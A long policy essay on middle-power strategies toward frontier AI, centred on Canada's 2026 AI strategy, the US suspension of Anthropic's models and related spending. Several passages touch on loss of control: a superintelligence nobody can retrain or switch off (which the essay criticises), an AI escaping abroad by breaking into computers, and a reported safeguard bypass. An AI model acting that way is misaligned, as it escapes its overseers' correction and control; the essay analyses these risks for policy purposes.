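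Most middle powers don't control a chokepoint in the AI supply chain, and those that do may not keep it for long. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by researchers linked to Conjecture and ControlAI, acknowledges that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by refusing supplies, but expects superpowers to develop domestic supply chains within "a handful of years". Threatening to cut off supplies would give superpowers a reason to build those chains faster, so a middle power would find it hard to use this leverage more than once.

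Britain and France also have nuclear weapons, but the same paper argues that a nuclear state's threat to deter dangerous AI development would be very unreliable. AI progress has no clear line for a rival to cross, and any nuclear strike would be out of proportion to a small breach.

### What dependence meant in June 2026

In June, Anthropic had to switch off Mythos 5 and a less restricted version, Fable 5, which it had released to the public on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived three days later and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Both models were already in use, so this was a recall rather than a delayed release. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

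The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had watched a demonstration of the technique and found that it exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a broader reason in his letter to the company. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Neither reason had much to do with Canada, France or Japan.

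Lutnick based the order on a 2018 law on exports of emerging technology. An expert told reporters that the department had never used this power before. Others doubted that the law covered models that customers use remotely, since nothing leaves the country. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. The department therefore had no duty to ask American diplomats how allies would react.

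The other six members of the G7 were "quite annoyed and upset", Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to diversify (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). At the G7 summit, Emmanuel Macron explored a scheme to supply the best models through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026).

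Washington lifted the controls on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic promised in return to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. None of these terms gave an allied government a guarantee or a say.

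Leicht called the episode a "red herring" in his 80,000 Hours interview, because American customers had lost Fable too, leaving foreigners no worse off. That was true of Fable, but in late June officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 while everyone else waited. For those days, American defenders had a tool that defenders in allied countries lacked. A middle power should plan for a longer gap in access.

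The case also shows how quickly a government can act when a frontier developer is based in its country. The US government removed one of the world's most capable public models from use within hours, which no middle power could have done.

### Allying with a superpower and hoping for respect

The least demanding strategy is to stay close to one superpower and trust it. A government that chose this would buy its patron's AI, support its diplomacy and supply it with minerals, electricity or research, without insisting on a binding promise in return. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". In a race for superintelligence, it succeeds only if the patron builds it first, keeps control of the system, avoids a war with its rival and then respects the sovereignty of an ally it no longer needs. If an official gave each of the four conditions an 80 per cent chance,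 assuming the earlier ones had held, the wager would have about a 41 per cent chance of success (0.8<sup>4</sup>). At 90 per cent each, it would have about a 66 per cent chance.

These odds make the alliance look worse than it is, because a neutral country would also suffer if the United States lost control of a superintelligence or fought China. Those two dangers count against the alliance only if it makes them more likely. It might do so if the ally's chips and electricity speed up the race, but it might also make them less likely if US officials listen to the ally's arguments for caution.

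The best argument for the wager is that AI may not overturn the international order. The paper's main scenarios assume rapid progress and no effective international agreement, and it states that it can't offer detailed forecasts for a world where progress levels off. In that world, an old alliance keeps its ordinary military and economic value, and a government that had quarrelled with its protector over superintelligence would have given up that value without gaining anything.

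Aligning with a great power can also bring quick rewards. *Why Today's Global Disorder Rewards Authoritarians* (Bayoumi, 2026) notes that the UAE secured access to advanced American chips in July 2026. The same month, Kazakhstan became the first country to join both Washington's and Beijing's main AI initiatives, so states may not have to choose one patron. But Leicht thinks the UAE had such trouble getting Washington to export chips that it couldn't ask for much else.

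The likely failure is that the patron changes its mind and the ally has no recourse. This happened in June without any hostility from Washington, which was dealing with a different problem and affected its allies' access as a side effect.

### Helping the United States in return for guarantees

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, also wants middle powers to help the United States, but to ask for something in return while it still needs their help. He reasons that the United States needs its allies' chips, diplomacy and armed forces because nobody knows whether it or China will build superintelligence first.

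Davidson's plan begins with access to frontier models, on the same commercial terms as American companies get and on comparable terms for allied armed forces. In return for guaranteed access, middle powers could host data centres. They could also buy large stakes in AI companies once these go public, or adopt American models so widely that the companies can't afford to lose them as customers. If Washington refused access, its allies would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Davidson concedes that this threat is far outside what governments will consider today. He suggests that, much later, allies could demand the means to disable American data centres if the United States broke the bargain.

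Davidson hopes, but does not predict, that access to AI models will be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. A model creates little value without factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the gain should go to whoever owns the rest of the business.

If the first stage fails and the United States is heading for total dominance, he proposes that its allies first ask it to slow down. If it refuses, they should ask it to design its superintelligence never to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty, which would still let the United States grow as rich as it liked.

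Davidson acknowledges that the promise binds only if Americans can't retrain the system, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or destroy its computers. They would therefore have to hand military and political power to an AI permanently. Their allies would need to check how the developers trained it and also work out who would win if Americans tried to take power back, which he compares to predicting the outcome of a civil war.

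Better verification wouldn't solve a worse problem. A system that nobody can correct or stop already meets half of the definition of loss of control. If its designers had made a mistake about its goals, the guarantee would prevent anyone from fixing it. An official who worries mainly about loss of control should therefore reject this part of the plan. Davidson's smaller requests don't have this flaw. He wants allies to press now for openness about the rules that the American government's AI systems follow, and for military AI that obeys international law.

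Leicht described to 80,000 Hours a narrower bargain that he calls "compute-for-access". AI companies are short of computing power to run their models. A country that can offer about a gigawatt of data centres within one to two years could ask a company to promise in writing that the country will get the same models as the American market. Leicht prefers contracts with companies to deals with Washington, because a government can reopen a deal over an unrelated issue. Britain's technology agreement with the United States, for example, ran into trouble after American negotiators brought up food safety standards in December 2025.

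He expects companies with such contracts to lobby Washington for exemptions. The precedent from June is discouraging, because restoring access took eighteen days even though Anthropic already had strong commercial reasons to restore it and its technical staff met officials almost daily. A data centre abroad might even weaken the company's legal position, since putting a copy of a model in another country looks more like an export than letting foreigners use it remotely.

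Leicht and Davidson also give conflicting advice on China. Leicht says that access to the most sensitive models will depend on meeting American security standards, which will include checks for Chinese ties. His interviewer recalled a report that Washington acted in June partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials accused of such ties. Davidson suggests that allies court Beijing for leverage when bargaining for access, but an ally that did so could lose that access.

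### Joining other middle powers to prevent superintelligence

The researchers who named the Vassal's Wager think middle powers should refuse it. In a follow-up proposal, they design a binding agreement through which middle powers would try to stop anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. The agreement is meant to complement a treaty with inspections, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), whose parties promise not to develop superintelligence. The coalition of middle powers would work to bring reluctant states into such a treaty.

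The agreement would take effect once its members made up at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population, so that the first states to sign wouldn't face a superpower alone. Members would then limit trade with outsiders in AI hardware, software and services. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would jointly increase the pressure in steps announced beforehand, from tighter trade controls to sanctions and finally economic isolation. For the most extreme cases, the agreement would recognise a right of self-defence. As membership grew, the disadvantages of staying out would grow too, until each superpower had more to gain from joining and constraining the other than from racing.

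The population threshold is harder to reach. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce roughly 30 per cent of the world's GDP but have only about 9 per cent of its people. To meet the threshold, they would need India, or several other large countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

This is the only one of the five strategies that directly addresses the danger that someone will lose control of a superintelligence, and members can pursue it without waiting for a superpower to take the lead. It would also place a heavy burden on members. They would restrict their own imports of American AI, in effect choosing a lasting version of what happened to them in June, and would have to expect retaliation.

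In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht praises the proposal as "admirably honest" about what it would take to stop superintelligence from outside, but thinks those requirements show why nobody will do it. Every member would gain a lot by breaking ranks, and a government that had second thoughts would have no easy way out. He sees no way that an American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, and expects little more enthusiasm from a Democratic one. Even the European Union's AI Act, a far milder attempt to influence American developers, has been delayed repeatedly. He expects the companies to ask Washington for help if any of its rules become a real burden.

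Leicht also argues that campaigning for such schemes does harm. Opponents in the United States can dismiss safety rules as European imports. Governments in middle powers come to think safety experts would use the country's scarce leverage for a global mission, and stop listening to them about anything else. He would rather those experts worked on defences against misuse, the economic effects of AI and national strategy.

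Responding to similar objections in an online discussion, one of the proposal's authors agreed that Washington could pressure members one at a time, conceded that the first version hadn't dealt with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. But penalties alone would not hold the coalition together. Its members' leaders would have to believe that even the best outcome of a race would leave their own state at a superpower's mercy. Another commenter objected that a superpower would accept enormous economic losses to get superintelligence if it thought the technology was two to five years away. The author found this reasonable, but replied that economic pressure might still slow the race and give middle powers time to take stronger measures.

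Leicht is more convincing on whether the plan is feasible than on whether it is in a middle power's interest. If superintelligence might kill everyone in Canada, preventing it is plainly in Canada's interest. Leicht says in a footnote that even if this is true, nobody has got very far in persuading people of it. That was a judgement about politics in January, and since then the break-in at Hugging Face and the company heads' September call for a slower pace have made the danger easier to explain, in Washington as well as elsewhere.

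His objection about defection still stands, and the plan's harshest measures are also dangerous because a superpower facing isolation might speed up its AI development or strike back. An official who agrees with the goal but finds the full plan reckless could support only the first step, which is to sign an agreement that binds nobody until enough others have signed. Signing would do little harm beyond some irritation in Washington, and it would show how many governments are serious.

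### Owning a model, or one link that others need

Carney's response to the events of June was to build and diversify. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI sovereignty. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes several ways to pursue AI sovereignty, which differ enormously in cost.

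The most ambitious strategy is a frontier model that several middle powers own together. Leicht estimated on 80,000 Hours that this would cost about US$500 billion over four years. Shared among the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, that comes to roughly 0.35 per cent of their combined GDP each year. They could afford it, but he doubts that any treasury would pay its share today, because the project has no obvious customers and the United States could press its members to stop. He still thinks a state that wants to be certain of not falling behind has no other option. In his view, a state that chooses any cheaper form of sovereignty is betting that frontier AI will matter less than people fear or that Washington will stay reasonable.

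Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), a group of 29 that includes Bengio, are more hopeful. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, they cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for a joint project. Both show that European governments can share the cost of difficult technology over many years. But Airbus took about three decades to overtake Boeing in deliveries, and a joint AI project might have only a few years.

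A middle power could try to spend less by staying a few months behind the leaders and publishing its model for anyone to use. Leicht objects that an independent project of this kind would cost almost as much as a frontier one and produce a worse model. A project that copied the leaders would need access to their models, which they may stop giving. Publishing the model would also give criminals and hostile states every dangerous ability a few months after it first appeared. And if a lead of several months makes the United States dangerous to its allies, a model that is always several months behind doesn't protect them.

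The more practical route for most countries is to specialise. Chatham House describes this as concentrating resources on one segment of the supply chain until others can't do without it. The segment needn't be chips. Leicht points out that a cancer drug designed by AI still has to be tested and manufactured, and that European, Japanese and South Korean companies are good at such work. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, see an opportunity in data centres and related equipment, but warn that democracies have little time to pull ahead.

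Taiwan has gone furthest with this strategy and also shows its limits most clearly. Small Wars Journal (2026) compares Taiwan with Finland and North Korea and concludes that economic indispensability gives a state durable independence only if it also has a military that makes it hard to conquer. Taiwan's chips are vital to the whole world, but it still can't be sure who would come to its defence. A country whose speciality is less vital or easier to copy should expect less protection from this strategy.

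### Leading in deployment

*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary by three guest authors for the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that middle powers should focus on putting AI to use. It accepts that Britain and Canada can't keep up in building ever larger models, but argues that this seldom matters. In most factories, hospitals and shipping companies, it says, a nearly state-of-the-art model is good enough, and the benefit comes from fitting it into people's work.

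They propose a partnership between the two countries with five parts:

- a joint fund for military AI that is ready to use
- shared purchasing, standards and verification
- joint testing of AI systems, which would build on Britain's AI Security Institute
- shared military trials and war games
- an exchange of specialists, with better public salaries for engineers in Canada

Other allies could join later. The plan would fit within ordinary budgets, and voters would see results in a few years. The joint testing would also be useful under any of the other strategies, because a government that understands frontier models is a better negotiator, customer and treaty partner.

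The weakness of relying on deployment is that access can be cut off. A hospital that had reorganised its work around Fable 5 would have suffered more in June than one that had never tried it. Davidson expects wide adoption to make AI companies reluctant to cut customers off, but the company didn't make the decision in June. Deployment therefore needs a fallback, such as a second supplier or an open-weight model that users can run themselves, and staff who have practised switching to it.

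Successful deployment could also make a country poorer relative to others. Leicht worries that if AI replaces workers in a middle power, income will move from wages to American companies that the middle power's government can't easily tax. If two equal economies grow at 2 and 5 per cent a year, the faster one is about a third larger after ten years, which is a tolerable difference. If they grow at 2 and 12 per cent, the faster one is two and a half times as large. The RUSI commentary says little about who would receive the profits.

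Leicht's own version of the strategy puts more weight on protection. He expects criminals and terrorists to target rich countries whose governments have paid little attention to AI. Since those governments can do little to change the models, he wants them to develop defensive technology faster than dangerous abilities spread, partly with money that Europe and some East Asian countries are already spending on rearmament.

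### Matching the strategy to the danger

| Strategy | Misuse | Loss of control | A rival's decisive advantage | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally and hope | Some help, through shared warnings | No help, and it may speed up the race | Helps against the patron's rival, but not against the patron | Makes it worse |
| Help the US for guarantees | Some help, through access to defensive tools | Little help, and an AI that nobody can correct would make it worse | Helps if the guarantees hold | Helps while the leverage lasts |
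| Prevent superintelligence together | Little help against existing models | Helps if enough states join and stay | Helps on the same condition | Ends it, by giving up much American AI |
| Build sovereignty | Little help, and open models may make it worse | Little help | Helps only with a model at the frontier | Helps |
| Lead in deployment | Helps if it includes defences | Little help, except through joint testing | No help | Makes it worse without a fallback |

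A government that responds to the events of June 2026 by spending on sovereignty is addressing the danger it has just experienced, but the spending may do little about loss of control. A country that owns its chips, data centres and model can still be harmed by an AI that escapes abroad, because the escaped copies need only computers they can break into. A national frontier project would also be one more place where an escape could start.

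Sovereignty policy could still fund a few helpful things, such as engineers who understand frontier systems, clean backups and the ability to disconnect data centres within hours. Officials would have to ask for these specifically, because a programme to build computing capacity won't produce them by itself.

Some of the strategies also rule each other out. A country can't easily promise to host an American company's data centres and also join a coalition that restricts trade with that company. A government that can't yet tell which danger is greatest could start with measures that are useful whichever it is, such as testing expertise, a second supplier and regular contact with other middle powers, and put off making threats it couldn't take back. Canada can probably take this approach for a year or two. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have less time, because their hold on the chip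 supply chain will weaken as the superpowers build their own supply chains.

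## How Canada has weighed AI risk

Canada's government made many of these choices in public during 2026, while its closest ally was threatening it with tariffs. In January, Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the world order was going through "a rupture, not a transition". He said great powers had begun to use tariffs, payment systems and supply chains as weapons, and that middle powers negotiating with them one at a time did so from weakness. He wanted different coalitions for different problems, and he wanted allies to share the cost of resilience because that is cheaper than every country building its own fortress.

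Carney mentioned AI twice, first as something Canada was investing in and then in a sentence about coalitions. The danger he had in mind there was dependence, and he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the giant cloud computing companies.

Carney also said in the speech that countries "earn the right to principled stands" by making themselves less vulnerable to retaliation. An official could use that line to argue that Canada should first become harder to punish and then ask Washington for something it doesn't want to give, such as limits on superintelligence. Carney didn't propose the second step, and so far Canada has worked only on the first.

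### What "AI for All" promises

Carney launched *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), subtitled "AI for All", at a Toronto hospital on 4 June. The strategy has six pillars.

| Pillar | What it covers | Some of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy | Privacy and online safety laws, elections, testing of AI models | C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
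| Empowering Canadians | Training, work placements, language and culture | C$50 million to help artists and other creators use AI |
| Powering shared prosperity | Use of AI by businesses, hospitals and government | C$500 million for regional adoption, C$500 million in financing for small firms, C$200 million for health projects |
| Building a sovereign AI foundation | Computing, data and researchers | More than C$2 billion in existing computing commitments |
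| Scaling Canadian champions | Growth capital, government purchasing, Canadian models | C$700 million for small firms' computing, C$500 million for a growth fund |
| Trusted partnerships and alliances | Joint projects, standards, exports, open-source AI | No sum stated |

The government treats safety mainly as a condition for adoption. It wants 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent, and reasons that people won't use a technology they think is dangerous. It cites research in which half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and concludes that low trust and poor AI literacy are holding the country back. That conclusion makes sense for a clinic that avoids a useful diagnostic tool out of vague unease. But if the worried half are right about the most advanced systems, better AI literacy won't protect them, and more trust could do harm.

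The government does not mention loss of control, superintelligence or extinction anywhere in the strategy. It comes closest when it promises to work with frontier AI companies and other countries to protect Canadians and critical systems from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". A generous reader could take that to include systems that act on their own. But the promise has no budget or deadline, and it appears in a list with watermarks, a certification scheme for trustworthy products and fraud prevention.

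The passage most relevant to loss of control describes LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI systems that are safe by design and could oversee the AI agents that frontier companies deploy. The government treated this work as industrial policy, placing the passage under the fifth pillar, on Canadian champions, next to a profile of the AI company Cohere, rather than under the first, on protecting Canadians. It writes that such research could become a world-leading solution to AI safety if it is developed well and scaled commercially.

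In *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), Carney promised to be honest about the risks. He named deepfakes, unsafe chatbots, disinformation, the loss of privacy and reliance on foreign suppliers, and warned that other countries could turn AI into a weapon against Canada, as they had with trade and payments. He credited Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio with helping to invent modern AI, but didn't mention that both now warn it could cause human extinction.

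The strategy was far more specific about dependence on foreign platforms than about loss of control. The government wrote that Canada's computing infrastructure must not rely on platforms that can be "restricted or withdrawn at the discretion of a foreign government". Eight days later, Washington confirmed this danger by ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two best models. The strategy's description of loss of control was too vague for the break-in at Hugging Face in July to confirm or contradict it.

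### The question in September

Existential risk from AI returned to the news in the second week of September. BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) traces the debate to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building it sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

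At a conference in Montreal on 16 September, someone asked Evan Solomon, the AI minister, whether he believed that AI posed an existential risk. "We take all the risks seriously," he said. He called the growing appetite for regulation a good thing, noted that such warnings weren't new, and said Canada had already done a lot, citing the C$50 million for the AI Safety Institute. He had cited the same sum in February, when an MP asked him about a pause. The government describes the money in its June strategy as an expansion, so this is probably a second C$50 million.

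He had reasons to avoid a direct answer. Saying yes would have raised the question of whether C$50 million was enough, while saying no would have contradicted Bengio, whose organisation he was about to fund. Either answer would also have been awkward because President Trump had called the danger a hoax two days earlier and Canada was in trade talks with Washington.

That day, Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would give LawZero up to C$300 million. The law firm Gowling WLG gives the split as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, is an attempt to build a new form of AI that is trustworthy from the start. No other Canadian spending targets loss of control as directly. The funding suits a country with little power over foreign developers, because a safety method that works can spread without anybody's permission.

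Still, neither LawZero nor the Canadian government can make an American company use LawZero's system. If safer AI turns out to be slower or more expensive, the companies under the most competitive pressure will be the least likely to adopt it. The investment would then need to be accompanied by rules in the countries where those companies are based, which Canada would have to seek through diplomacy.

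### A week of announcements in Montreal

On 29 October the government released its first national security strategy in more than twenty years, *The Plan for a Stronger Canada*. BetaKit's *Canada’s new national security strategy puts tech front and centre* reports that the 13-page document lists frontier AI as a challenge alongside great-power rivalry, authoritarian aggression, climate change and pandemics. On paper, this is close to what the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement asked for.

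The government's answer to all these challenges is to build up eight sectors of the economy. Emerging technologies, including computing for AI, come first, followed by critical minerals, defence, energy, transport, medicines, food and financial systems. Stronger domestic industries would help a country cope with climate change or a pandemic. But the main response to frontier AI is to have more Canadian AI, which protects against a foreign supplier cutting Canada off but not against a model escaping from its developer.

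More details may follow, as the government promised plans on nearly forty policy points. Most of these commitments have no costs, legal text or delivery dates yet, according to NetNewsLedger's *Ottawa puts economic resilience at centre of new national security plan* (2026). Ministers also intend to propose new national security legislation within a year and to review the whole security and intelligence system, including its oversight bodies.

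On the same day, Carney announced that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, which makes language models for businesses and governments. He told reporters that a few companies in a few countries own the most powerful models, and that this concentration puts national sovereignty at risk (Boursorama's *IA* (2026), in French). Solomon told BetaKit that the investment gave Canadians control of their own destiny, and that "sovereignty is a form of safety".

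The slogan is true of dependence but not of loss of control, and the investment offers only limited protection even against dependence. Nvidia, the American chip company, is also an investor, and the government concedes in its June strategy that Canada gets its AI chips almost entirely from abroad. The government also expects Canadian companies to need about 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, while the sovereign projects it was negotiating in June would supply 0.85 gigawatts, or around 15 per cent of that. Daniel Perry of the Council of Canadian Innovators, an industry group, made a similar point about intellectual property, telling BetaKit that Canada's dependence has "simply moved onshore" if foreigners own the technology.

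Carney timed the Cohere announcement for the start of a summit with the European Union. The summit ended on 30 October with a new "Alliance for the Future". *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future with deals on defense* (News, 2026) lists planned cooperation on sovereign cloud services, computing, data and AI models. Canada will also join the body that coordinates Europe's shared supercomputers, according to *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* (The Brussels Times).

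WAM's *EU, Canada launch strategic alliance covering AI, critical minerals, Ukraine support* (2026) describes the deal's AI partnership as also aimed at developing safe systems. Perhaps more significantly, a senior EU official said in The Straits Times' *EU, Canada to ‘withstand shocks together’ with new alliance* that the two sides would align their policies on AI. If that came to include the European duties on the most capable models, which cover loss of control, Canada would adopt a binding rule on the danger that its own strategy left out. It might equally mean matching technical standards so that companies can sell on both sides of the Atlantic.

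The federal budget, *Masters of Our Destiny*, followed on 5 November. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) reports that it promises Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign computing and restates the support for Cohere and LawZero. The paper also reports that 19.2 per cent of Canadian firms now use AI, up from 6.1 per cent in 2024. This growth is a success by the strategy's main measure, but it also means that a sudden loss of access would hurt about three times as many firms as in 2024.

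### What the government is paying for

| Purpose | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Public spending, June strategy |
| LawZero | C$150 million | Canada's share of the joint investment with Germany |
| Computing for small and medium-sized firms | C$700 million | Addition to an existing fund |
| Regional adoption and commercialisation | C$500 million | Programmes run by development agencies |
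| Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion | Purchase of shares, in stages |
| Defence | About C$60 billion a year | 2 per cent of GDP |

The defence figure is an estimate. Defence Industry Europe's *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s first Defence Industrial Strategy* reported in February that Canada was on track to meet NATO's target of 2 per cent of GDP that fiscal year, and Canada's GDP is roughly C$3 trillion. At that rate, the C$200 million for the institute and LawZero together would pay for a little over one day of defence, and the Cohere investment would pay for about ten. Carney has promised to double defence spending by 2030.

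Cohere is getting eight times as much as the two safety bodies combined. This exaggerates the difference in what taxpayers give up, because the government receives shares it could later sell, while LawZero is a non-profit. The government also bought the shares on what Carney called a commercial basis, alongside private investors. A fairer comparison is between the institute and the programmes that promote adoption. The C$500 million for regional adoption alone is ten times the institute's new money, and the institute got the same amount as the programme for artists.

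Canada's institute is also small by international standards. Even if it spent the whole C$50 million (about £27 million) in one year, that would be less than half of what Britain's institute spends annually. It will probably have to spread the money over several years.

None of this shows that C$200 million is too little. Using the earlier method for Canadian programmes, which values a life at C$8 million, the spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone in Canada by about 0.6 in a million. LawZero could plausibly achieve that reduction if its approach works at all, but it could also achieve nothing. The case for spending much more depends on whether other Canadian projects are as promising, and the government has given no sign that it has looked for them.

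The Cohere deal might also include safety terms. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* lists the company's commitments: at least 1,000 technical jobs, C$1.7 billion for computing infrastructure by 2030, a Canadian headquarters, and continued work with the AI Safety Institute. It isn't public whether the last commitment lets the institute test a model before Cohere releases it, or delay a dangerous one. In BetaKit's November *Q&A* with Solomon, the interviewer asked why Canadians shouldn't expect to learn more about the terms.

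Solomon also said that the deal gives Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology", as BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake* reports. According to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*, the funding round values the company at nearly C$36 billion, so C$1.6 billion would buy only about 4.5 per cent of it. A law would normally give a government more control over how a company trains its models than a small stake would.

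### Rival views of what Canada should do

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a non-profit, thinks the federal government should lead global talks on AI's most serious dangers. MPs and senators have signed a statement by ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. Krueger went further, telling Parliament that slowing AI should be every country's top foreign policy priority.

Canada has some of what a host needs. In the June strategy, the government cites its part in the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI and the Global Partnership on AI as proof that it has led before. But both dealt with principles and cooperation, and required far less of the superpowers than a limit on frontier models would. Canada also talks to both superpowers. Carney said at Davos that he had just concluded a strategic partnership with China, and he wants a new one with the United States. However,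 a host can't do much unless Washington and Beijing want to attend, and Canada has little to offer either of them in return.

Branka Marijan of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* that the government treated AI as a domestic economic matter while the United States and China were building their policies around strategic advantage. She thinks the strategy glosses over how competition between those two countries can speed up unsafe deployment and make the world less stable. She wants a foreign policy for AI that covers alliances, standards, export controls, access to computing and military uses, and that names the international forums where Canada means to lead. She also wants Canada to talk to states that don't share its values, as rivals did during the Cold War.

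Her criticism was fair in June, when the strategy's best diplomatic idea was a technology alliance with Germany that still lacked detail. Canada addressed part of it in October by announcing a much larger agreement with Europe and a security strategy with a section on foreign policy. It has not addressed her point about rivals, since nearly all of its AI diplomacy is with friendly countries and is mostly about building and buying AI together.

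Other critics focused on security at home. In August the organisers of an expert forum that included da Mota (2026) called the strategy "silent" on security and military matters. That's too strong, because the government does mention cyber threats and promises to favour technologies with both civilian and military uses. Eom (2026) describes the strategy better in *AI for All, Security for Whom?*, as having the vocabulary of a security document and the "architecture of an industrial one".

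Ministers reply that the deal is meant to support industry. François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, called Cohere the "poster child" for government investment and argued that scale matters in strategic industries and that other countries support their own AI companies. BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* reports mixed reactions. Some in the industry asked whether the government should be picking winners, and Jim Balsillie, the former co-head of the company that made the BlackBerry, argued that the deal undermines the case for strategic public investment. The critics objected to the deal as economic policy, and neither they nor the minister discussed whether it makes AI safer.

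A more fatalistic view is that Canada has too little power over the most extreme risks to organise its policy around them. Even Marijan, who wants Ottawa to do more, accepts that decisions in Washington and Beijing will shape AI "regardless of what Ottawa does". On this view, the government was right to focus on jobs, privacy and dependence, where it can get results.

The premise is mostly true, but it only partly supports the conclusion. Canada can't stop an American company from training a dangerous model, but it can pay for research that others might use, as it does with LawZero, and prepare to limit the damage at home whatever other countries decide. Its lack of power is a reason against an expensive campaign for a halt without partners. It's also odd for the government to cite weakness when Carney's foreign policy rests on the claim that middle powers aren't powerless if they act together.

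### Why the choice is harder for Canada

Like every other middle power, Canada has to deal with American AI companies, but it also shares a continent and a defence system with the United States and does most of its trade there.

Canada's purchase of F-35 fighter jets shows how hard it is to loosen those ties. In March 2025, Ottawa suspended its plan to buy 88 of them because of trade disputes and Trump's talk of annexing Canada. UA.News' *Canada unveils first security strategy in over 20 years* reports that Canada has still bought 16, and that the first two arrived less than a week before the security strategy was published. If Canada can't easily give up American jets during a dispute over its own independence, it will find it just as hard to stop relying on American AI.

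Trade creates a more immediate problem. *EU considering Canada as 'associate member,' von der Leyen says* (2026) notes that Canada's approach to Europe already risks angering Trump during trade talks. Carney accepted that risk to reduce Canada's dependence on the United States. Asking the United States to slow its AI development would further strain relations, and Trump could respond with a tariff on unrelated goods such as cars or lumber.

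Canada relies on intelligence shared through the Five Eyes, its alliance with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. If a Chinese laboratory came close to superintelligence, or an American one had a serious accident, Ottawa would probably learn of it from its allies. A public quarrel with Washington over AI could make those warnings slower or less complete, which gives Canada another reason to avoid one. In its security strategy, Canada promises larger contributions to the alliance and more intelligence collection and analysis of its own. Some of that new capacity could go towards monitoring frontier AI, which would leave Canada less reliant on what the United States reports about American companies.

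Canada's research reputation is its best asset in this field. Bengio's warnings carry weight abroad partly because neither he nor his country stands to gain from a race. Canada could gain such an interest through Cohere, which the government already calls one of a handful of frontier companies in the world. The estimated computing power behind Cohere's models has so far been below the usual threshold for that label, but with up to C$7 billion in new funding, the company could well cross it. Canada would then have the legal power to supervise a frontier model during training for the first time. But its government would also own part of the company, and might hesitate to support an international limit that reduced the value of its shares.

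### Which danger comes first in Ottawa

| Danger | Documents | Money | Leaders' attention | What Ottawa has risked or given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Central to both strategies | Up to C$1.6 billion for Cohere, C$700 million for computing | Carney's speeches in January, June and October | Friction with Washington during trade talks |
| Misuse | Deepfakes, fraud, cyber attacks, election interference | Part of the institute's C$50 million, and cyber security budgets | Carney's June speech | Little until new laws bind companies |
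| Loss of control | Unnamed in June; frontier AI is a listed challenge in October | C$150 million for LawZero, part of the institute's C$50 million | Solomon's remarks in September | Nothing beyond the money |
| A rival's decisive advantage | A warning that leading AI nations will shape the balance of power | No separate sum | Mostly as part of the concern about dependence | Nothing specific |

Dependence ranks first on all of these measures, but it is less clear what ranks second. Ministers talk far more about deepfakes and online harm than about losing control of AI, yet LawZero is getting three times as much funding as the whole institute. Ottawa may care more about loss of control than it says publicly, or it may have funded LawZero mainly because a famous Canadian runs it and Germany was willing to share the cost. The evidence fits both explanations, and Solomon's answer in September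 doesn't settle which is right.

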